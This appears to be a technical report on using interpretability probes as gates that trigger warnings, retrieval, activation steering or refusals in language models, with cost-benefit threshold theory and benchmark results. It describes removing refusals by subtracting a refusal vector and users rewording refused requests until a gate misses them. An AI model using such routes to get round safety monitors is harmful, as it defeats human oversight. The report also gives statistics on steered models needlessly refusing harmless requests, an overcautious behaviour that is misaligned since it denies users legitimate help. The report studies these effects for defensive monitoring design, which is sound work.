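# Using Interpretability Probes to Decide When a Language Model Should Be Warned, Steered, Given Documents or Stopped

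## Probes, gates and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers and predicts something from them, such as whether a request is dangerous or whether the answer under way is wrong. A probe gate uses that prediction to control when the system around a language model intervenes. The model runs as usual while the probe's score stays low. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a warning, fetches documents, refuses the request or alters the model's internal numbers. Each intervention has drawbacks, such as delay, expense or the refusal of a harmless question, and each helps only in some cases. A gate is worth having if it finds those cases well enough to keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the drawbacks.

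Probes started out as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to measure how well each layer separated the image classes. They compared the classifiers to thermometers because they take a reading without influencing the network. When a probe is used as a gate, its reading does affect the model, because it determines whether the model is warned, steered, given documents or stopped.

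### Reading an activation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token, based on that token and those before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts on the next. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

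A linear probe turns an activation h into a score p between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The weight vector w has the same number of entries as h, and the dot product w·h multiplies their matching entries and sums the results. Adding the constant b gives a total, which the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps to a score between 0 and 1. One can picture w as a direction in activation space, and the score is higher the further h lies along it.

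To train a probe, researchers collect texts in which some condition holds and texts in which it does not, run the model over them and store the activations at one layer. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that push scores towards 1 on the positive examples and towards 0 on the negative ones. The language model's weights do not change. A simpler method is to set w to the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one, without any fitting.

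What a probe detects depends heavily on its training examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe from 306 true statements, each with its last five words cut off. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. The probe used only the activations over the truncated statement, whose wording was the same in both cases. With less carefully controlled data, a probe can respond to vocabulary instead. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could do substantial harm. Their probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging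 it when they deleted the word "emergency".

### From many token scores to one

A 500-token prompt produces 500 activations at every layer, but a gate needs one number. Pooling reduces the probe's scores for these tokens to a single score. Last-token pooling keeps only the score at the final position, where the activation can reflect all the earlier text. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens. Maximum pooling takes the highest score, which catches one dangerous phrase in a long text but also allows a single spurious high score to determine the result.

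A moving average reduces the spikes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested one version, among others, in which each new average is half the current token's raw score (w·h + b) plus half the previous average. The highest average becomes the score for the whole text. A single raw score of 4 among zeros then gives a text score of 2, while three 4s in a row give 3.5. More elaborate probes learn which tokens to weight.

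No pooling rule works best for every task, because the relevant evidence appears at different positions in the text. When Bajwa and Poesio looked for high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token did best and last-token probes did worst, as McKenzie and colleagues had also found. Last-token probes did best at detecting sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. The replies in that dataset shared a template and differed only in their closing words, so averaging across tokens diluted the signal from those words.

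### The gate and its three choices

The gate fires if the pooled score is above a threshold. Suppose a probe for dangerous requests computes w·h + b = 1.2 on some prompt. The logistic function turns this into a score of 0.77. With the threshold at 0.7, the gate fires, and the system adds a vector to the model's activations to make it more likely to refuse. On another prompt the sum is 0.41 and the score is 0.6, so the gate doesn't fire and the model answers as it would have without one.

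A gate that makes a single decision per question chooses between two answers the model would give anyway, one with the intervention and one without. Its effect is therefore easy to reconstruct from separate runs with and without the intervention. In the experiments of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the gated run reproduced the steered answer wherever the gate fired and the unsteered answer everywhere else, on at least 99.7% of questions. Such a gate can improve answers only on questions where the intervention helps.

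Designing a gate involves three choices that are easy to run together: what to read, when to read it and what to trigger.

Deciding what a probe should read means choosing the layer, the tokens and the condition to detect. A direction that detects a behavior well may not steer it well, and the best layer for each may differ. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio found that probes worked best at layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. The best layers for detection and steering coincided only for deception. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave better detectors and the difference of means gave better steering vectors, but this pattern did not hold for sycophancy. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that steering along the probe's direction will be useful.

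A probe can read activations before generation, at each token or after a span of text. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives access to activations inside vLLM, a widely used engine for running models. One demonstration reads the last prompt token and estimates the chance of a fabricated answer before the first word appears. Another scores an agent's next step before the agent acts, looking for instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. A token-by-token probe can react in the middle of an answer. A probe that waits for the complete response has the most information, but it runs too late to save any of the computation used to generate that response. Whether the saved computation or the extra information matters more depends on the intervention.

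Choosing which intervention to trigger is separate from deciding when to trigger it. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for medical answers in which a lightweight probe checks every token to determine when to intervene. A decoding method that needs more compute runs only after the probe fires and determines how to intervene. The choice also depends on access to the model's activations. A gate that adds a warning only needs to read them, but one that steers must also be able to overwrite them, and ordinary serving software often permits neither.

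### What a gate can trigger

The interventions in use differ a good deal in cost and in how far they reach into the model.

- A warning adds text to the context, for instance an instruction to recheck the previous step.
- Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers.
- Regeneration discards a suspect passage and has the model write it again.
- Branch-and-pick samples several continuations and keeps the one that the probe scores as least suspect.
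- Re-ranking changes the order of the model's candidate next tokens over a risky stretch of text.
- Refusal declines the request, or withholds an answer that the model has already written.
- Escalation passes the case to a more expensive classifier or to a person.
- Steering changes the activations during generation.

Steering has a formula of its own:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α sets the strength and h' is what the next layer receives. The basic method goes back to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which computed v by subtracting the activation for one prompt, such as "hate", from the activation for its opposite, "love". Later work usually averages over many examples. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how models decide to call a tool, v is the mean activation before tool calls minus the mean activation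 before answers without one. Adding v promotes tool calls and subtracting it suppresses them. If α is too small, steering has no effect, but if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy tests, the judged coherence of replies fell from above 9 out of 10 at a mild setting to 1 at the strongest.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds the gate to the formula, which then amounts to h' = h + gαv, where g is 1 if the activation is similar enough to a stored pattern and 0 otherwise. Once the condition is met, the method keeps adding v at every later step of the answer.

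### Measuring how well a gate fires

Suppose a gate screens 1,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous, and fires on 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of dangerous requests on which it fires, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests on which it fires, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Its precision, the share of firings that are correct, is only 40 out of 135, or about 30%, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. Someone who saw only the recall and false positive rate would probably think the gate was much better than it is.

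Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how a gate performs at its one chosen threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, yet at a false positive rate of 1% their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%.

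A probe can also have a high AUROC on the wrong task. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes that detected them with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. The same probes were close to chance at predicting which of the corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer. A gate built on them would fire reliably on corrupted problems, including those where the model would have recovered without help.

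A threshold chosen on one dataset may not perform as well on another. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set the thresholds of four probes to give a 1% false positive rate on one set of responses, but measured rates of 2.5% to 6.8% on the test set. Other researchers set the threshold at 0.5, at a percentile of past scores, or where recall exceeds the false positive rate by the most. Another option is to derive it from how much harm false positives and false negatives each do.

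Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that the condition holds in about 70% of cases scored 0.7. A gate doesn't need calibrated scores, because a cut-off can separate positives from negatives as long as the positives rank higher. Calibration alone is also of little use. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether an answer is right. The confidence that models stated in words had the smallest calibration error, but mostly because, after adjustment, it stayed near the average success rate of 28%. Agreement among ten sampled answers was worse calibrated but about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

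Probes often work as one part of a cascade, a sequence of classifiers in which one that needs little computation screens everything and passes only some cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The probe clears cases that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and leaves the rest to a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a cascade that sends every exchange scoring above a single threshold to a second classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the probe can flag exchanges often.

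### The alternatives to a probe gate

The simplest alternative to using a probe is to intervene on every input. This misses no case that needs the intervention, and it may well be the right choice when the intervention is harmless. It works badly for refusal, because the model also refuses harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues applied a refusal vector to every input of a small Qwen model, the model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

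Separate text classifiers, which read the conversation rather than the model's activations, tend to be more accurate than probes. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Guan and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982 for probes and 0.995 to 0.996 for text classifiers. The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In an earlier Anthropic report, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported that linear probes performed on par with a classifier 2% of the main model's size.

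Using the model's own output probabilities takes even less compute. A gate can fire when the probability of the chosen tokens is low, or when the distribution over first tokens is unusually spread out. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared token probabilities with a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. Part of the probe's advantage may come from recognizing hard questions, because on a second set of puzzles, token probabilities plus simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Difficulty cannot explain all of it, because when one answer to a question was right and another was wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

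One can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply depends on the form of the question. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels and as a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When asked for a number, the models gave 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces some of the disagreement to how the studies measure the two.

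Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another. They also compared the probes with a classifier based only on which words the question contains, a baseline few probe studies include. On factual questions, the probe at the earliest informative layer failed to beat this classifier in 9 of 11 settings. The probe at its best layer beat the classifier in all 11, but choosing the best of 21 depths after the fact makes the probe look better than it is.

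## What theory says a gate can gain

Whether a gate beats these alternatives depends on the probe's accuracy, how common the condition is, how much the intervention helps when it is needed and how much it harms when it is not. The arithmetic for combining these quantities is much older than language models. Engineers worked out parts of it for machines that read checks, and physicians did so for deciding whom to treat.

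### The value of a gate

Call a case true if the condition the probe looks for is present, and negative if it is absent. The base rate π is the share of cases that are true. Intervening brings an average benefit B on a true case and does an average harm C on a negative one. Both are net figures, relative to leaving the model alone, so they include the delay and computation that the intervention uses up. The gate has recall t and false positive rate f, and running the probe costs k per case. Correct firings then make up πt of all cases and false alarms make up (1−π)f, so the gate's average value per case is

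πtB − (1−π)fC − k

Always intervening is worth πB − (1−π)C, because t and f are both 1 and there is no probe to run. Never intervening is worth 0.

The gate has to beat both of these policies. It beats never intervening if πtB > (1−π)fC + k, which means that the benefit of the correct firings exceeds the harm of the false alarms plus the running cost. It beats always intervening if

(1−π)(1−f)C > π(1−t)B + k

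The left side is the harm the gate avoids by leaving negative cases alone. The right side is the benefit it loses by missing true cases, plus the overhead of running the gate.

The gate in the earlier example screened 1,000 requests and fired on 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. If stopping a dangerous request gains 10 units and refusing a harmless one loses 1, the gate gains 400 units and loses 95, a net gain of 305 before subtracting anything for running the probe. Refusing everything gains 500 and loses 950, a net loss of 450. If each false alarm lost only 0.1 units, refusing everything would net 405 units and the gate 390.5, so the gate would do worse even if running the probe took no resources. If each false alarm lost 5 units, the gate would lose 475 units and gain only 400, so doing nothing would be better.

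The gain from any gate also has a limit. A perfect gate with no overhead is worth πB, so it beats the better of the two blanket policies by the smaller of πB, the total benefit available, and (1−π)C, the total harm of intervening on every negative case. When an intervention is nearly harmless, (1−π)C is close to zero and even a perfect probe adds almost nothing.

### Where the threshold comes from

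Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold, so the designer still has to choose one. Suppose the probe's score p is calibrated, so that the condition holds in a share p of the cases with that score. Intervening on those cases gains pB and loses (1−p)C on average. It pays when pB > (1−p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(B+C)

If B is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the gate should fire on many requests that are probably harmless. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The running cost k does not affect the threshold because it is the same whether or not the gate fires. The base rate does not affect it either, but only because a calibrated score already accounts for it. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on evaluating medical prediction models, derives the same ratio for a physician weighing the profit of treating a sick patient against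 the loss from treating a healthy one.

The idea of basing a threshold on losses goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow considered a machine that read numerals printed in magnetic ink, some of them smudged, and could either name a character or reject it as too ambiguous. He assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for errors and lowest for correct readings, and had the machine choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he expressed this rule as a threshold. Let c be the loss for a rejection divided by the loss for an error, after subtracting the loss for a correct reading from both. The machine should reject a character if the probability of its best guess is below 1 − c.

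With two classes, this rule produces two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers "positive" above 0.8, "negative" below 0.2 and rejects everything in between. Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade has the same structure. The 2020 paper also points out that the rule never requires the exact probability; scores of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same decision.

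Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, whatever the character really was. Most interventions are different, because refusing a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one have very different consequences. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, covered this more general case by assigning a penalty to each of the four combinations of decision and truth. The threshold depends on only two differences between these penalties. C is how much worse it is to act than not to act on a negative case, and B is how much better it is to act than not to act on a positive case.

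Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A widely used dataset on bank loans assigned a cost of 0 to rejecting a bad customer and 1 to rejecting a good one. But a bank that rejects a customer has the same amount of money whether the customer was good or bad. The missed profit should be counted as a benefit of approving the loan, and entering it as a cost of refusal mixes two baselines. It is easy to make a similar mistake with a gate. If the model would have refused a dangerous request anyway, a gate that refuses it first gains nothing, although a count of correct firings would include it as a success.

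If costs differ from case to case, the threshold should too. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Chow's rule extends in the same way, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a rejection cost that depends on the input. A gate on a language model could use a lower threshold for questions about drug doses than for questions about film plots.

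### Base rates, reminders and refusals

Suppose a probe has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, which would be a good result for most of the probes described so far. If the base rate is 20%, then 20,000 of 100,000 cases are positive. The gate fires on 18,000 of them and on 800 of the 80,000 negatives, so its precision is about 96%. If the base rate is 0.1%, only 100 cases are positive. With the same probe, the gate fires on 90 of them and on 999 negatives, so its precision is about 8%. To reach a precision of even 50% at the lower base rate, with the same recall, the probe would need a false positive rate of 0.09%.

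Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on the intervention. Firings do more good than harm on average if the precision is above C/(B+C), the same ratio as before. Suppose a correct reminder to recheck the answer and a correct refusal each do 1 unit of good, while an unnecessary reminder does 0.01 units of harm and an unnecessary refusal does 1. The totals per 100,000 cases, excluding the resources used to run the probe, are as follows.

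| Intervention | Base rate | With the gate | Every time | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Reminder | 20% | 17,992 | 19,200 | Always remind |
| Reminder | 0.1% | 80 | −899 | Use the gate |
| Refusal | 20% | 17,200 | −60,000 | Use the gate |
| Refusal | 0.1% | −909 | −99,800 | Never refuse |

For reminders, the gate with 8% precision is worth having, but the gate with 96% precision is not, because reminding the model every time works better than using it. For refusals, only the gate with 96% precision is worth having. These results depend on the ratio of C to B, not on severity itself. If letting one dangerous request through did 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, refusing at 8% precision would be worthwhile.

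Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, described the same pattern for medical tests. They derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A physician should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test only between them. By the same reasoning, and again leaving out running cost, a gate using the probe above is worthwhile for refusals at base rates between about 1.1% and 91%, and for reminders between about 0.01% and 9%. A running cost narrows both ranges.

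The base rate also changes what a score means. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and a score calibrated on such data is far too high where true cases are rare. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the score. In terms of odds, it divides the odds implied by the score by the odds of the condition in the training data, then multiplies the result by the odds of the condition in deployment. A score of 0.9 from a probe trained on balanced data implies odds of 9 to 1. The corrected probability is 69% at a base rate of 20%, and 0.9% at a base rate of 0.1%.

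Finally, the rates depend on whether they are measured per token or per answer. If a probe checks an answer at 100 points and has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, it would fire at least once on 63% of harmless answers if the checks were independent. Scores on neighboring tokens are usually similar, so the real figure will be lower, but a per-token false positive rate is still a poor guide to how many answers the gate will interrupt.

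### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

The value formula uses recall and the false positive rate at a single threshold, along with π, B and C, which are not part of AUROC. Two probes with the same AUROC can therefore have very different values.

Suppose two probes for dangerous requests are tested on 1,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. Probe A scores 30 of the dangerous requests above every harmless one but doesn't separate the other 20 from the harmless requests. Probe B scores 570 of the harmless requests below every dangerous one but doesn't separate the other 380 from the dangerous requests. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.8. With the values in the table, a refusal gate built on probe A gains 30 units by firing only on the 30 dangerous requests with the highest scores. Probe B has no useful threshold for refusals, because catching all 50 dangerous requests means refusing 380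 harmless ones. Probe B is better for reminders. Reminding the model on the 430 requests that probe B doesn't mark as clearly harmless gains 46.2 units, while the best policy with probe A is to ignore it and remind the model on every request, which gains 40.5.

Medical statisticians handle this problem with decision curve analysis, which plots a prediction model's net benefit at a range of thresholds. In this report's notation, net benefit is πt − (1−π)fC/B, the value formula without the running cost and divided by B. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically useful only where its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one. *Predictors of Salvage After Re‐Exploration of Compromised Free Anterolateral Thigh Flaps* evaluated a surgical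 prediction model with an AUROC of only 0.622 and found that it beat both policies at thresholds from 0.23 to 0.80. The study had 58 patients, so the exact range is uncertain, but a modest AUROC does not rule out a useful gate.

### Detecting a condition and predicting an effect

So far B has been an average. In practice it varies, because some wrong answers are easy to correct with a warning and others are not. The quantity that matters for a given case x is the effect of intervening on it, meaning the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome without it:

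effect(x) = p(x)·B(x) − (1 − p(x))·C(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the condition is present, and B(x) and C(x) are the benefit and harm for cases like x. If B and C are the same for every case, the effect rises steadily with p, so a probe that detects the condition also identifies the cases where intervening helps most. If B or C varies between cases, the probe may not identify the cases where intervening helps most.

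The invented figures below show how much the two can differ. A model answers 1,000 questions of three kinds, with and without a warning to recheck its work.

| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong without warning | Wrong with warning | Correct answers gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calculations with careless slips | 100 | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Facts the model never learned | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
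| Easy questions | 800 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

Suppose a probe gives every question its true probability of error: 0.9 for the unknown facts, 0.5 for the calculations and 0.01 for the easy questions. The probe is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC for detecting errors is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate fires only on the unknown facts. Its precision is 90%, but it gains nothing because rechecking cannot supply a missing fact. A gate that fired only on the calculations would have a precision of 50% and gain 30 correct answers. Lowering the first gate's threshold to 0.4 would also gain 30, but with twice as many warnings. If we count each warning as a loss of 0.2 correct answers, the first gate at the lower threshold has a net loss of 10 answers, while the gate on calculations has a net gain of 10.

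Retrieved documents help only if they contain something the model lacks. In *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, Biau and Boyer (2026) analyzed a simplified system that chooses between a model's own prediction and one based on similar stored examples. They proved that the best gate uses the stored examples only when their expected error, plus a penalty that grows with their distance from the question, is lower than the model's own expected error. In a simulation, they made the model favor the wrong answer in one region. The best gate switched to the stored examples where they were close enough to be reliable, but kept the model's prediction in the rest of the region, even though the model was just as wrong there. This rule is an ideal, because it requires knowing the true probabilities of the answers, but it shows that a gate needs an estimate of how reliable the stored examples are as well as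 a probe for the model's ignorance.

A simpler correction applies when the intervention fails unpredictably on some true cases. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extended Pauker and Kassirer's approach to treatments that sometimes fail, so that the threshold depends on the chance of success. If an intervention succeeds on a share s of true cases and brings no benefit on the rest, sB replaces B and the threshold becomes C/(sB+C). With B at 9 and C at 1, the threshold is 0.10 for an intervention that always works and 0.31 for one that works on a quarter of true cases.

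One response is to train the probe on effects from the start. A researcher can run a model on the same question with and without a warning and label the question by the difference, whereas a physician can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The probe only has to classify whether the effect exceeds a threshold, which *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) separates from the harder task of estimating the effect. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) evaluates such classifications by the average outcome when only the cases with a high predicted effect receive the treatment. For language models, this means comparing the final answers under different gates, and not just how well the gates' probes detect errors.

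Detecting the condition can still be the better strategy. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reviews evidence that targeting people by their predicted outcome sometimes works better than targeting them by the predicted effect of treatment. Effects are often small and noisy, so estimates of them can lead to more wrong decisions than a biased but steadier prediction of the outcome. The same trade-off arises for language models, because an answer can change between runs by chance, and a researcher may need many samples per question to tell a real effect from luck. Targeting by outcome works when the outcome is a good guide to the effect, so a probe for errors is a reasonable substitute for an estimate of the effect if more likely errors are at least as easy to fix as less likely ones. In the invented example they are harder to fix, and the substitute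 fails.

### What the calculation assumes

The threshold C/(B+C) is optimal only if the scores are calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class gave better results on satellite and aerial images. A designer can also ignore the formula and search for the threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out data. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) compared the two approaches on 12 datasets, using decision trees. The searched threshold did better on nine and tied on one. The search works with uncalibrated scores if they rank cases well, but it requires labeled cases that resemble those the gate will meet.

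Chow's 1970 paper offers a way to check calibration. If the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without identifying the errors. Chow suggested comparing the trade-off curve that a designer's assumptions predict with the one measured in practice. The check is simpler for a gate, because the average score of the requests it flags should equal its precision. If those scores average 0.8 and a reviewer finds that only 30% of a random sample of the flagged requests are dangerous, the threshold formula cannot be trusted with those scores.

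A stable base rate is another assumption, though a fairly mild one. Elkan's correction can handle a change in the base rate as long as the true cases and the negatives each still look like the earlier ones. If the inputs change, recall and the false positive rate change with them, and adjusting the odds will not restore them.

The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts to the gate. A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again. If a gate catches 90% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Training that rewards a model for outputs the probe scores as safe can unintentionally have a similar effect. In both cases t is no longer a fixed property of the probe, because the probe misses a growing share of the true cases that remain.

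## Benchmark experiments on gated steering and refusal

Most benchmark experiments on gated steering concern refusal or toxic language, and some concern wrong answers. Adding a refusal vector to every input blocks harmless requests too, so C is large and a gate can prevent a lot of harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that subtracting the vector makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

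These experiments have to measure both how much steering changes the target behavior and how much damage it does elsewhere. A stronger vector usually increases both, so a gated method can seem less damaging than an ungated one merely because it steers less. Some researchers test the same vector at the same strength with and without the gate and report both effects. Others set a limit on the damage and let each method steer as strongly as the limit allows.

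### Conditional activation steering

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the gated method of Lee and colleagues, adds a refusal vector when an activation matches a second vector, called the condition vector.

To build the refusal vector, they combined 100 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, with 100 pairs of typical response openings, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"). For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the opening words for the refusal vector and over the whole prompt for the condition vector. They then centered the activations, used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most, and took this to be the difference between the two groups.

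At run time, the gate compares an activation h with the condition vector c at one layer. It takes the projection of h onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c, and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection:

s = sim(h, proj_c h)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In this formula, it equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. Harmful prompts may therefore score higher than harmless ones at one layer and lower at another, so the gate can be set to fire either above or below its threshold. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection before computing the similarity. On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, their gate fires if s at layer 7 is below 0.048.

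A grid search selected the combination of layer, threshold and direction with the highest F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Unlike the threshold C/(B+C), F1 does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. The search also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the selected threshold may give poor precision where harmful prompts are rare.

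Lee and colleagues then tested the gate on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts without steering and 83.3% with CAST, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. A Qwen 1.5 model went from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, whose developers had trained it to refuse, refused 88.4% of harmful prompts and 3.0% of harmless ones. Without the gate, the same refusal vector raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts on all seven models in the study.

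Conditions can also be combined with logical rules. Lee and colleagues rewrote 1,300 Alpaca prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime planning, and built a condition vector for each topic. A rule such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse" applies when the prompt's similarity to either condition vector passes that vector's threshold. Reversing the comparison gives "if not health advice, then refuse", which restricts a model to one subject. Such a rule also covers topics absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the model refuses everything outside the chosen subject. Restricting a model this way worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which resemble the other topics more closely. Rules that add refusals on some topics and remove them on others tended to interfere with each other.

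### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The harmless test prompts in that study came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. They were everyday tasks that don't look much like requests for help with a crime, so a gate could do well on them by picking up on tone or vocabulary. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with matched negatives. For each of several models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, another language model wrote 19 variants that kept the harmful intent, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reused the alarming words. A classifier then judged whether each response was a refusal.

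The comparison isolates the gate fairly well, because the ungated method and CAST used the same refusal vector at the same strength.

| Model | Harmful refused, no steering | Harmful refused, ungated | Harmful refused, CAST | Harmless refused, no steering | Harmless refused, ungated | Harmless refused, CAST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% | 95.6% | 82.5% | 1.4% | 33.2% | 17.6% |
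| Mistral 7B | 32.2% | 89.9% | 67.5% | 0.8% | 36.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 88.4% | 81.5% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 87.1% | 58.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% | 23.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0% | 62.5% | 44.6% | 1.4% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

On the four smaller models, the gate reduced needless refusals by an average of 29 percentage points, but it also reduced correct refusals by 18 points. If half of all requests were harmful, the gate would be worthwhile as long as the benefit of refusing a harmful request was less than 1.6 times the harm of refusing a harmless one. If one request in 20 were harmful, the limit would be about 31 times. Neither figure applies to everyday traffic, because the harmless prompts in these tests were written to be confusing.

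On Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the test at 109 billion parameters, steering on every input worked better than gated steering. The gate barely changed the rate of needless refusals and lowered the rate of correct refusals by 18 points. This is only one model, but it shows that a gate's benefit depends on how severe the ungated vector's side effects are.

Canesse and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. The ungated vector lowered the smaller models' scores by 6 to 22 points, while CAST lowered them by at most 3.4. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST reduced the score by 0.07 points, yet the model refused 29% of the matched harmless prompts. A general exam can miss most of the damage if it occurs mainly on questions that resemble the targeted ones.

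### Scaling the strength token by token

CAST either adds the whole vector or leaves the activation alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, mixes the original activation with the steered one:

h' = (1 − p(h))·h + p(h)·T(h)

T(h) is the activation after any steering method has changed it, and p(h) is the output of a logistic-regression probe, between 0 and 1. If T adds a vector λv, the formula simplifies to h' = h + p(h)λv, so a token with a score of 0.1 receives a tenth of the vector. Each steered layer has its own probe, which scores every token separately.

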